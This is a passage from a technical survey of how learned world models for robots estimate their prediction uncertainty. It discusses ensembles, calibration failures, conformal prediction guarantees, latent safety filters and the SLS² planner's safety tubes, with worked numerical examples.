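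A small change to the loss can ruin the uncertainty estimate. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the code for the four-legged robot's world model described in the first section. The model's loss draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and squares the sample's error. On average this equals $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is lowest at $\sigma = 0$ no matter how noisy the data are. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error one step ahead. Using the likelihood loss reversed this collapse, but the predicted standard deviation then stayed almost the same for every input. The policy relies on disagreement between the model's five predictors and never uses this variance.

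Disagreement is the signal that an *ensemble* provides. Engineers train $M$ networks on the same data, or on random resamples of it, from different random starting weights. If network $m$ predicts mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, the ensemble's mean and total variance are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

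Suppose five networks predict that the robot will stop at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The aleatoric variance is 0.01 and the epistemic variance is 0.02, so the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.03}$, or about 17 centimetres. More data should bring the five means together but leave the aleatoric variance unchanged.

A *Bayesian neural network* replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over all the weights that fit the data. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so methods approximate it, for instance by switching off random units at each prediction. Each random version of the network acts as an ensemble member, so the same formula applies.

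A *Gaussian process* doesn't use a neural network. It treats the unknown function as a random draw from a family in which nearby inputs have similar outputs, and a chosen length scale $\ell$ sets what counts as nearby. In a common version, one noise-free observation at distance $d$ leaves a fraction $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$ of the original variance, which is 22% at half a length scale and 98% at two. Uncertainty therefore rises away from the data by construction, but the rate depends on $\ell$. The standard computation also grows with the cube of the number of observations, which rules it out for large collections of video.

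Other methods measure how unusual the input is, without using the prediction. Some compute the distance from the current latent state to the training data. Others train a network to compress and reconstruct familiar inputs, and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) cautions that such networks sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, so the reconstruction error is not a calibrated probability. An unusual input also does not always lead to a worse prediction. For example, a ceiling lamp that is lit for the first time makes the image unusual but does not make the route prediction less accurate.

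Running several copies of a video model with billions of parameters takes too much computation, so large video models need a more efficient method. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* adds a small network that takes the video model's internal features as input. For each small part of the predicted latent video, it outputs the probability $q$ that the error is below a threshold. One version trains this network on the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the error was below the threshold and 0 if not. If the error is below the threshold with probability $p$, the average score is lowest at $q = p$, so the training rewards accurate probabilities.

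### From planning to penalties

PETS (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) made ensembles a standard part of model-based reinforcement learning. Each member outputs a mean and a variance. The planner sends many imagined trajectories through different members, and they spread out because of both noise and disagreement among the members. The planner picks the action sequence with the best average result, carries out the first action and plans again.

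A year later, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues argued in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the probabilities in such a planner should be calibrated. *Recalibration* corrects them using held-out data. If only 80% of outcomes fall below the model's 90th percentile, the corrected model treats that value as its 80th percentile and moves the 90th higher. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, their agent reached state-of-the-art performance with half as many samples as the leading method.

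MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) addressed agents that learn only from recorded data and cannot check their plans in the environment. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = \widehat{r}(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

The derivation of the simulation lemma shows what this could achieve. The same steps work with the real environment and the model exchanged, so that the average runs over the states the policy visits inside the model, and the real value function weights the errors. If $\lambda u$ is at least as large as the one-step error in value at each of those states, then

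$$J(\pi) \ge \widehat{J}(\pi) - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \widehat{\mu}_t^{\pi}}\bigl[u(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\widehat{\mu}_t^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states and actions at step $t$ of a rollout. The right-hand side is the policy's value under the penalised reward. An engineer can compute all of it without running the policy in the real environment.

This is close to the reliability score that a proof needs. But the inequality requires $u$ to bound the error, and MOPO's experiments take $u$ from the variances an ensemble predicts, without proof that they bound the error. Wang and colleagues note that the paper on COMBO, a later method, reported settings where explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to impair performance. The penalty's scale can also cause problems. When Singh trained policies in models whose predictors disagreed more than the released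 model's, the same penalty led the policies to end their imagined episodes immediately.

Ensembles are still common. *WIMLE* (2026) trains seven world models on resampled data and uses rollouts of at most eight steps. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty signal both to reward exploration and to exclude unreliable rollouts from policy training. For these uses, the score mainly has to rank predictions correctly.

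### Training uncertainty to grow with the horizon

Tuning a penalty's weight can correct a constant error in scale, but not one that changes during the rollout. To cover 68% of outcomes, Singh had to multiply the ensemble's spread by 6.6 one step ahead, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. The policy trains on rollouts of 100 steps, so a penalty weight that suits the first step is too small by a factor of nearly five at the last.

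In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) train a world model to be less certain the further ahead it predicts. They pretrain it on large video collections that record no actions. The future in such videos is ambiguous because it depends on what the agent does next, so they argue against training a model to predict a single future. Their model, HAUWM, is an ensemble of probabilistic predictors. During pretraining, it predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and an additional "horizon-calibrated uncertainty" loss encourages the predicted variance to increase with that distance. After fine-tuning for control, HAUWM significantly outperformed earlier methods on three sets of simulated tasks: MetaWorld, the DeepMind Control Suite and RoboDesk.

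Better control is evidence that the uncertainty estimates help, but not that they are the right size. In the stable systems of the previous section, rollout error levels off, so a variance that keeps growing would become too large. In unstable systems, the error grows exponentially, so a variance that grows more slowly would become too small. The variance should also grow less once the agent chooses the actions, because the model no longer has to allow for every possible action.

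Errors usually grow with the horizon, so a score that also grows with the horizon will correlate with error even if it contains no other information. Singh therefore compared the ensemble's spread with a simple count of steps. The spread ranked errors better from eight steps onwards. Among predictions at a single rollout depth, its correlation with error was still 0.42, so it carried information about particular predictions. The same comparison would be a useful test for HAUWM.

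### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble's disagreement does not measure errors that all its members share. If each prediction is the truth plus a common error $b$ and an individual error $e_m$, then $b$ cancels when the ensemble mean is subtracted in $\mu_m - \mu$, and the spread measures only the individual errors. For example, five networks trained on data with no forklift in the shortcut may all predict that the shortcut is clear even when one is there.

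Young shows that good training can make disagreement between networks a worse measure of epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, an outcome had a probability of either 10% or 90%. The two were equally likely, and the available data did not indicate which was correct. The best forecast was therefore 50%, and eight networks converged on it. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. Over many such cases, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, so no calibration test would reveal the problem.

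Training can also make ensemble members disagree for reasons unrelated to the data. For linear models with more weights than observations, Young proves that the ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the reported uncertainty on the same data.

The robot's model has a more ordinary version of this problem. Its five predictors are separate output layers on one shared network, and Singh found that they share 89% of their parameters. Five independently trained models were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, but still far too confident. The standard rollout feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors, which removes their accumulated differences at every step. When each predictor continued from its own output, coverage within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%, still about half the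 target.

### Outside the training data

Likelihood training cannot constrain a network's uncertainty in regions without data, because the loss is an average over the training examples. The variance the network outputs in those regions is extrapolated. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which uses a learned model to keep an agent within a safe set of states, describes how to obtain a model that is provably calibrated under changed conditions as an open question, and uses an ensemble as a heuristic substitute.

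Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested how well disagreement among five predictors tracks their prediction error on a simulated running task. The predictors shared a pretrained image encoder. On states and actions from a policy trained for the task, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678. Under random behaviour it was 0.027, which is indistinguishable from zero. Less familiar starting states and less familiar actions each weakened the correlation.

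An equal mixture of this score and a measure of distance from the training data ranked errors slightly better for these five predictors. Vakalis then applied the same mixture, without refitting, to two other kinds of world model. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the error.

| Score | TD-MPC2 (trained with rewards) | LeWorldModel (trained without rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
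| Distance from training data | 0.521 | 0.140 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.756 | 0.388 |

The mixture did slightly worse than disagreement alone in both cases. The result comes from one mixing rule on one task, but it gives little reason to assume that a correction developed for one model will work on another.

A high uncertainty estimate can even become falsely low during a long rollout. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent latent models used in the Dreamer family on four simulated tasks, with rollouts of 50 steps. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, ensemble disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drift towards well-known regions of latent space, where the ensemble agrees. The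 models also systematically overestimated rewards, so a policy trained on these rollouts would learn from predictions that are inaccurate and too optimistic.

Berger and colleagues' visual evidence for the drift is qualitative. In a model that predicted physical states directly, by contrast, unfamiliar rollouts became unstable and uncertainty rose. But the gap between disagreement and error appeared in both types of latent model they tested. They suspect the cause is how these models represent the world. If so, a better uncertainty estimator would not be enough.

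The evidence for video models is more limited. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) gives each generated video one uncertainty score and finds that the score falls as accuracy rises. The correlation is significant at the 99% level on one dataset but only at 89.9% on another. The paper calls this calibration, but the correlation is evidence only that the score tends to rank more accurate videos as less uncertain.

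*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* tests calibration directly. On recordings similar to the training data, the estimates were well calibrated, but even there confidence correlated only weakly with the size of the error (−0.373 and −0.172 for two versions of the method). To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers collected 50 trajectories of a real robot arm, ten for each of five changes: background, lighting, clutter, target object and the appearance of the gripper. In their examples, the confidence maps still marked the hallucinated regions. The researchers describe the estimates under these conditions as calibrated too, but acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

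### What an average can hide

A world model's uncertainty estimates can be well calibrated on average but unreliable in one region. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes. The intervals contain the outcome for 890 of the 960 predictions in a corridor, but for only 10 of the 40 in a shortcut. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but coverage in the shortcut is 25%.

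A video model's calibration can vary widely between scenes. Sadeghi and colleagues found that the model HappyHorse sent a ball down the two arms of a fork equally often, as it should. But in a lottery with twenty numbered balls, it drew the same ball in every usable video. A calibration score averaged over the two scenes would not accurately describe the model's behavior in either one.

A planner can make this worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a search for high predicted returns can find the places where the model errs in the policy's favour. Wang and colleagues point out that scores that are calibrated on average may still be miscalibrated for the plans selected for execution.

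### A rough score as raw material

An uncertainty score that ranks errors well can be useful even if its size is wrong, because a later step can correct the size using held-out outcomes. Singh tried the simplest correction, one multiplier for each rollout length, fitted on nine recorded episodes of the robot and tested on the tenth. Coverage within one standard deviation was within ten percentage points of the 68% target at all six lengths. At 100 steps, however, coverage within two standard deviations was 84% instead of 95%, because very large errors were more common than under a Gaussian distribution. The released model may also have been trained on these episodes. For models tested on episodes that were definitely not in their training data, pooled coverage after correction was close to the target, but coverage in individual cases often missed it.

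Conformal prediction, covered in the next section, avoids the Gaussian assumption. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a world model's uncertainty.

Rescaling cannot add information that the score lacks. Multiplying every value by the same number, or otherwise only stretching or compressing the scale, leaves the order of the values unchanged. Under random behaviour, where Vakalis found almost no relation between disagreement and error, rescaled intervals could still reach 90% coverage on average. But their width would be almost unrelated to the actual error, so an agent could not use it to tell a safe route from a dangerous one.

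## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a world model?

Conformal prediction corrects the size of an uncertainty score using only the ranking of past errors by size. Its guarantee holds for any error distribution and any model, however poor.

### The rank argument

*Split conformal prediction* is the computationally cheap version of the method. It has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
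2. Run it on $n$ held-out cases and record each error, $R_i = |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$.
3. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$, and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest error, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, set $q$ to infinity.
4. For each new case, predict the interval from $\hat{y} - q$ to $\hat{y} + q$.

Suppose an engineer has 99 recorded stops of the warehouse robot and wants 90% coverage. Then $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$. If the 90th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the engineer adds a margin of 12 centimetres on either side of every predicted stopping point.

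The proof takes a few lines. Add the new case's error to the 99 old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ties can only help). The interval contains the true outcome exactly when that rank is at most 90. In general,

$$\Pr(R_{n+1} \le q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The argument doesn't depend on the network's design, the number of its inputs or the distribution of the noise, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but with a larger $q$. The formula also implies that a finite interval needs at least 9 held-out errors for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

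An agent can't use intervals of constant width to tell which route is safer. To vary the width, the engineer can divide each error by the model's uncertainty estimate $\sigma(x)$ before sorting, and then predict $\hat{y} \pm q\,\sigma(x)$. For Singh's four-legged robot, $\sigma$ could be the ensemble's spread, and $q$ would replace the multiplier Singh fitted. The coverage guarantee holds for any $\sigma$, even one that ranks errors badly.

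### Exchangeability

The coverage theorem in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) assumes *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration and test cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Informally, nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though the cards aren't independent.

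Robot data can easily violate the exchangeability assumption. Errors on the training data are usually smaller than errors on new data, because the network was fitted to those cases. Consecutive steps of a run resemble each other, and rollout errors tend to grow with time, so a thousand steps from one run are not a thousand exchangeable cases. The usual remedy is to treat each whole run as one case.

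A change in behaviour reduces coverage more. The coverage of Mittal and Gupta's prediction sets fell from 90% to 55% when only the mix of actions changed. Weighted methods are meant to correct for such a shift, and adaptive methods, such as the one in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), adjust the sets in response to new errors. Both kinds of method change the guarantee.

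### Coverage on average and coverage at one state

The basic guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that the probability averages over both the random draw of calibration cases and the new case. An engineer, however, calibrates once and then uses the same $q$ for months. If an unlucky calibration set makes $q$ too small, every later prediction made with it has less than the promised chance of covering the true outcome.

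Vovk bounds this effect for independent cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set, the miss rate is at most

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The paper also gives a sharper version based on the binomial distribution. For a nominal miss rate of 10% and a confidence of 95%, the two versions give these limits:

| Calibration cases | Simple formula | Binomial version |
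|---|---|---|
| 99 | 22.3% | 15.3% |
| 999 | 13.9% | 11.6% |

A proof about one particular robot should use the figures in the table instead of 10%. The gap shrinks as data accumulate.

More data of the same kind won't fix an average that hides a dangerous region. In the earlier example, coverage was 90% overall but only 25% in the shortcut, and the marginal guarantee allows this. What the robot needs is coverage at its present state:

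$$\Pr\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every state } x,$$

where $C(X)$ is the predicted set. Vovk proves that no useful method can promise this for every possible distribution. If the outcome is a real number, then at almost every state that has zero probability of recurring exactly, the predicted set must have infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In a continuous space, all states are of this kind.

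This is because finite data cannot rule out unusual behavior close to $x$. Suppose the environment behaves normally except in a tiny region around $x$. If the region is small enough, the data will almost certainly miss it, and the method will output the same set whether or not the region exists. To contain the true outcome in both cases, the set has to include nearly every possible outcome.

If a state recurs with positive probability, such as a numbered loading dock, the engineer can still calibrate on visits to that state alone. Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that methods which assume a smooth distribution can approach coverage at each state as data accumulate. But the safety proof then depends on smoothness, which could easily fail at the edge of a shelf. According to *Conditional predictive inference with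 $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), researchers have proved similar impossibility results for estimating a conditional mean or median.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker requirement, coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. A method can meet it by raising its overall coverage. If a group makes up 10% of cases and the prediction sets miss more than 5% of them, those misses alone exceed 0.5% of all cases. An overall coverage of 99.5% therefore ensures at least 95% in every group of that size or larger. But the resulting sets can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without restricting the groups.

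Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups chosen in advance. Vovk sorts the calibration cases into categories and calibrates each category on its own errors, though somebody has to think of the categories beforehand. Suppose the engineer makes the shortcut a separate category, and the robot has visited it twice. For 90% coverage, $k = \lceil 3 \times 0.9 \rceil = 3$, which exceeds the two available errors, so the interval is infinite. This is the right result, since it marks the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has visited it at least nine times.

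Local calibration uses neighbourhoods of similar states, so the groups don't have to be named. Barber and colleagues define a version that considers every ball (all states within some distance of a centre) that contains $x$ and enough of the data, and uses the largest error bound among them. With $n$ calibration cases, it gives nearly the best sets of its type if the number of dimensions is well below $\delta n / (\log n)^2$, up to an unspecified constant. For $\delta = 10\%$, that quantity reaches 12 at about 11,000 cases and 192 at about 310,000, so local calibration is far more practical with a compact latent state.

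### When the encoder drops the hazard

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example of good average coverage with a dangerous exception. The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The block appeared in the camera image but not in the ball's position and speed readings. A *safety filter*, a program that checks each proposed action, braked the ball whenever a learned danger score was too high.

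Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filter on hazards, meaning actions after which the ball would touch a wall or the block. They took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th smallest danger score. By the rank argument, a new hazard passes the filter with probability at most 11/599, below their chosen limit of 2%. In the test, the filter that read the planner's latent state let through 1.8% of all hazards, consistent with the guarantee, but 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block.

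The encoder had discarded information about the block. Mootz and colleagues compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The latent states within each pair were almost identical, and the filter made the same decision for both scenes every time. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels retained information about the block, and its filter let through 2.9% of block hazards and 2.1% of all hazards. That filter refused 16.1% of safe actions, while the filter on the planner's latent state refused 30.2%.

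An engineer could treat block hazards as a separate category and calibrate on them. That would restore the 2% limit, but a filter that can't locate the block could meet it only by rejecting many more actions everywhere. The experiment covers one maze and one world model. Its guarantee applies to the random actions in the recorded data, and Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to actions chosen by a planner for future work.

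### From one step to a trajectory

A plan needs every prediction along the way to hold. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divides the allowed failure probability for the whole trajectory, $\alpha$, equally among its $T$ steps. Each step gets a miss rate of $\alpha/T$, and adding these rates, as for the ten-step delivery, gives $\alpha$.

The cost is a demand for very high coverage at each step. For a 5% failure probability over 20 steps, each step may miss only 0.25% of the time. A finite bound requires

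$$\lceil (n+1) \times 0.9975 \rceil \le n,$$

which first holds at $n = 399$. With 398 cases, the bound is infinite. With 399, it equals the largest error in the calibration set, so one freak error determines the margin.

The alternative is to give each calibration run a single score, its worst error:

$$M_i = \max_{1 \le t \le T} \frac{R_{i,t}}{w_t},$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is the error of run $i$ at step $t$ and $w_t$ is a weight. If whole runs are exchangeable, so are their worst errors, and the rank argument applies once to the entire trajectory. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) contains short proofs for both approaches. The table gives the smallest number of calibration runs that allows a finite bound at 95% coverage.

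| Steps | Divided failure budget | Worst error of each run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 199 | 19 |
| 20 | 399 | 19 |
| 100 | 1,999 | 19 |

With 399 runs and 20 steps, the worst-error method uses the 380th smallest score instead of the largest error at each step, so it is less sensitive to outliers.

The weights matter because errors usually grow during a rollout. If all the weights are equal, the late steps determine the worst error, and the early steps get margins that are much too wide. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) chooses the weights by optimisation. Its regions were tighter than those from a divided budget in both case studies. The gain was larger where the error distribution had longer tails, since extreme quantiles widen the regions most there. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments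 with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) also reports tighter regions from a normalised worst error. The engineer should choose the weights on separate data, because fitting them to the calibration runs would make those runs look better than new ones.

Both approaches bound how far a trajectory may stray from its prediction. Using such a bound in a safety proof also requires finding which states the errors could lead to. Reachable-set methods, such as the one in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), are designed to do this.

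### SLS²: safety tubes in latent space

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines these pieces in a planner called SLS², which works from camera images. Its world model compresses each image into a short vector and adds the change since the previous image, so the latent state $s$ includes a kind of velocity. For the three tasks with safety constraints, $s$ has between 10 and 24 dimensions. A small network $f$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action $u$.

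The system calibrates the prediction error first. For a recorded transition, the error is the vector $e = s^{+} - f(s,u)$, where $s^{+}$ is the latent state that actually followed. Nath and colleagues estimate a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s,u)$, which describes the directions in which errors tend to be large, and give each error the score $e^{\top}\Sigma(s,u)^{-1}e$. If a plan of $T$ steps may fail with probability $\delta$, they take the conformal quantile $q$ of these scores at a miss rate of $\delta/T$. The error set is then the ellipsoid

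$$\mathcal{E}(s,u) = \{\, e : e^{\top}\Sigma(s,u)^{-1}e \le q \,\}.$$

The matrix can in principle adapt to the state and action. Nath and colleagues compute it with a neural network for one task, Reacher, but use a single fixed matrix for the other two, Cube and Rope. With a fixed matrix, the ellipsoid is the same everywhere, so it doesn't indicate whether a region is well or poorly explored.

The *in-domain set* serves that purpose. It is another ellipsoid, which Nath and colleagues size to contain 90% of the calibration states. The planner must keep all its possible future states inside this set. A classifier on the latent state predicts whether a state violates the task's constraint. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier's threshold on held-out violations, much as Mootz and colleagues calibrate their filter.

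The planner then computes a trajectory and a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it. A *tube* surrounds the planned states and is meant to contain every state that errors within the ellipsoid could produce. Feedback keeps the tube narrow. Suppose a model can be wrong by 1 centimetre at each step. Without feedback, the tube may extend 10 centimetres either side of the plan after ten steps. If feedback halves each existing deviation before the next error arrives, the total deviation stays below $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 2$ centimetres. The planner accepts a plan only if the tube satisfies the safety constraint. It then carries out the first action and plans again from the next image.

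Theorem 1 of *Pixels to Proofs* states that all latent states and actions of a plan stay inside their tubes with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof applies the conformal guarantee to each step, adds up the miss probabilities and concludes that, if no step misses, the feedback rule keeps the trajectory in the tube. It needs three assumptions:

- At each step, the error score during operation is exchangeable with the calibration scores.
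- The ellipsoid the planner uses at the planned state contains the one at the state the robot actually reaches. A fixed matrix makes this automatic for Cube and Rope, but not for Reacher.
- The feedback rule works for every error in the ellipsoid, under a linear approximation of the world model around the plan.

The linear approximation leaves a gap. If $\zeta_k$ and $v_k$ are the planned state and action at step $k$, the actual deviation obeys

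$$s_{k+1} - \zeta_{k+1} = A_k(s_k - \zeta_k) + B_k(u_k - v_k) + \rho_k + e_k,$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the derivatives of $f$ and $\rho_k$ is whatever the linear approximation leaves out. Calibration bounds $e_k$. The proof in the appendix treats $e_k$ as the only disturbance, so it is valid only if $\rho_k$ is zero or the disturbance set is large enough to cover it too. The network is nonlinear, and the planner's disturbance set is the conformal ellipsoid with no allowance for $\rho_k$. The remainder may be small near the plan, but the theorem does not establish that.

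Exchangeability is also doubtful. The calibration data came from the same expert rollouts that Nath and colleagues used to train the models. If the network trained on those transitions, its errors on them are smaller than its errors on new transitions would be. Fresh data wouldn't remove the doubt, because SLS² chooses different actions from the experts. The in-domain set keeps the planner among familiar states, but those states and actions may still occur at different frequencies in calibration and use.

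The theorem covers a single plan of five steps for Reacher and ten for Cube and Rope. Nath and colleagues set the miss level at 10% for Reacher and Cube and 40% for Rope. If these levels apply to a whole plan, the guarantee for Rope is only 60%. A complete run involves many plans. The recorded Cube episodes last up to 100 steps, and at 1% per step the summed bound on misses reaches 100% over that length, which guarantees nothing. The theorem also concerns latent states, so a claim about physical safety must also allow for the classifier's mistakes.

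In simulation, SLS² was much safer than planners without tubes. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles. In Cube, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 centimetres, although the model tended to lift the gripper higher. In Rope, two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The table gives the share of safe runs.

| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
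|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100% | 94.29% | 100% |
| Constraints and in-domain set, no tubes | 100% | 30.56% | 69.44% |
| Constraints only | 100% | 25.00% | 77.78% |
| Earlier latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37.14% |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54.29% |

The Cube result is the most striking. With about 35 runs per task, 94.29% means 33 safe runs out of 35. The true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence, but the difference from 30.56% is too large to be due to chance. The improvement came mainly from the tubes. Adding only the in-domain set to constrained planning changed safety by a few points on Cube and slightly lowered it on Rope. SLS² sometimes gave up the goal for safety, reaching it in 88.57% of the Rope runs, while the unconstrained planner always reached it.

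These results support using safety margins more than they support the 90% figure, because a hand-chosen margin of similar size might have produced the same safety rates. Testing the theorem would require counting how often the real latent state left its tube. Nath and colleagues show example rollouts in which it stayed inside. Their experiments on real robot arms used the planner without tubes or constraints.

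### Calibrating the chance of staying safe

A system can predict the chance that something will go wrong instead of bounding every latent error. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images to predict whether a vehicle or other system will be in a safe state a given number of steps later. In their "composite" designs, a world model first forecasts the future images or latent states, and a separate network classifies them as safe or unsafe. Their "monolithic" designs predict safety directly from past images.

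Mao and colleagues first correct the predicted probabilities with standard recalibration methods. They then divide the validation cases into bins of equal size and attach an error bound to each bin. To get the bound, they repeatedly draw random groups of cases from the bin, with replacement. For each group they compute

$$\left|\,\text{average predicted chance of safety} - \text{actual share of safe cases}\,\right|,$$

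and take the conformal quantile of these differences. If the bound is 0.09 and the predicted chance is 95%, the interval runs from 86% to 100%.

Their theorem guarantees that another random group from the same bin will have an error within the bound with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is an average, so it gives no interval for the chance of safety in a particular situation. A bin may mix states that are almost certainly safe with others that are quite dangerous. The random groups also come from a fixed set of recorded cases, so drawing more groups makes the quantile more precise but adds no information about new runs.

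Tests on separate data provide the missing evidence. Mao and colleagues used a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car called a Donkey Car, with a target coverage of 95%.

| | Racing car | Cart and pole | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the error bounds | 96.24% | 96.09% | 98.52% |
| Average error bound | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.063 |

Recalibration greatly reduced the expected calibration error in the simulated tasks. For the composite model with discrete latent codes, the error at the longest horizon fell from 0.0515 to 0.0002 for the racing car and from 0.259 to 0.011 for the cart. On the physical car it fell only from 0.221 to 0.146.

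The models that produced the well-calibrated probabilities often got the yes-or-no answer wrong. At 180 steps, the same composite model labelled about 36% of the racing car's unsafe outcomes as safe. Mao and colleagues conclude that predicting a probability suits such uncertain systems better than predicting a label. An average bound of nine percentage points is still wide for a safety proof, because the difference between a 5% and a 14% chance of failure may determine whether the robot should move.

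### Calibrating an alarm for unfamiliar predictions

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a world model is too uncertain to trust. Its system, UNISafe, measures disagreement among an ensemble of predictors and treats a predicted transition as a possible failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. It then trains a backup policy inside the world model to avoid both known failures and these uncertain transitions. The backup takes over when the robot's usual policy proposes a risky action.

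Seo and colleagues set the threshold by reducing each calibration trajectory to one number, a high quantile of its uncertainty values, and taking a conformal quantile of those numbers. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the uncertainty in a new trajectory from the same distribution stays below the threshold for at least a fraction $1-\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of the steps. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it does not guarantee a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar situations, because a calibration set cannot represent situations that nobody has recorded. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not show that predictions below the threshold are accurate.

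The alarm still reduced failures in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the unfiltered policy failed in 41% of runs, a latent safety filter without the uncertainty measure in 30%, and UNISafe in 20%. Another version, which did not separate noise from lack of knowledge, failed in 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 8% for UNISafe.

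Seo and colleagues also found that the share of unsafe states a detector catches depends on what it checks. In a test with a simulated car, a detector that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked familiar flagged 56% of unsafe states. One that also considered the action flagged 87%, and UNISafe's ensemble flagged 95%. The explanation is that a world model can turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking prediction. Berger and colleagues later observed something similar in long rollouts. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore estimates the model's errors from real observations during operation and uses those estimates to correct the predicted safety of each state.

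## Can a learned abstraction come with its own error bound?

Conformal prediction measures a model's errors after training. Another approach is to design the model so that its error appears directly in a theorem. This approach groups the environment's states into a finite number of codes, learns the transitions between codes, and estimates how much the codes' behaviour differs from that of the states they represent. Because the model is finite, a verifier can analyse it completely. If the difference in behaviour is small, the verifier's results also hold for the real environment, within a known margin.

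### When two states may share a code

*Bisimulation* defines when two states can be merged without losing anything. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels (such as "collision") and, under every action, the same reward and the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the video game Asteroids, where the asteroids' colours vary at random without affecting play. Two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar.

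Suppose the warehouse robot can be at one of three junctions, where its only action is to drive on. The run then ends in a collision or a delivery.

| State | Collision | Delivery, lamp lit | Delivery, lamp dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor junction, lamp lit | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Corridor junction, lamp dark | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Shortcut junction | 30% | 70% | 0% |

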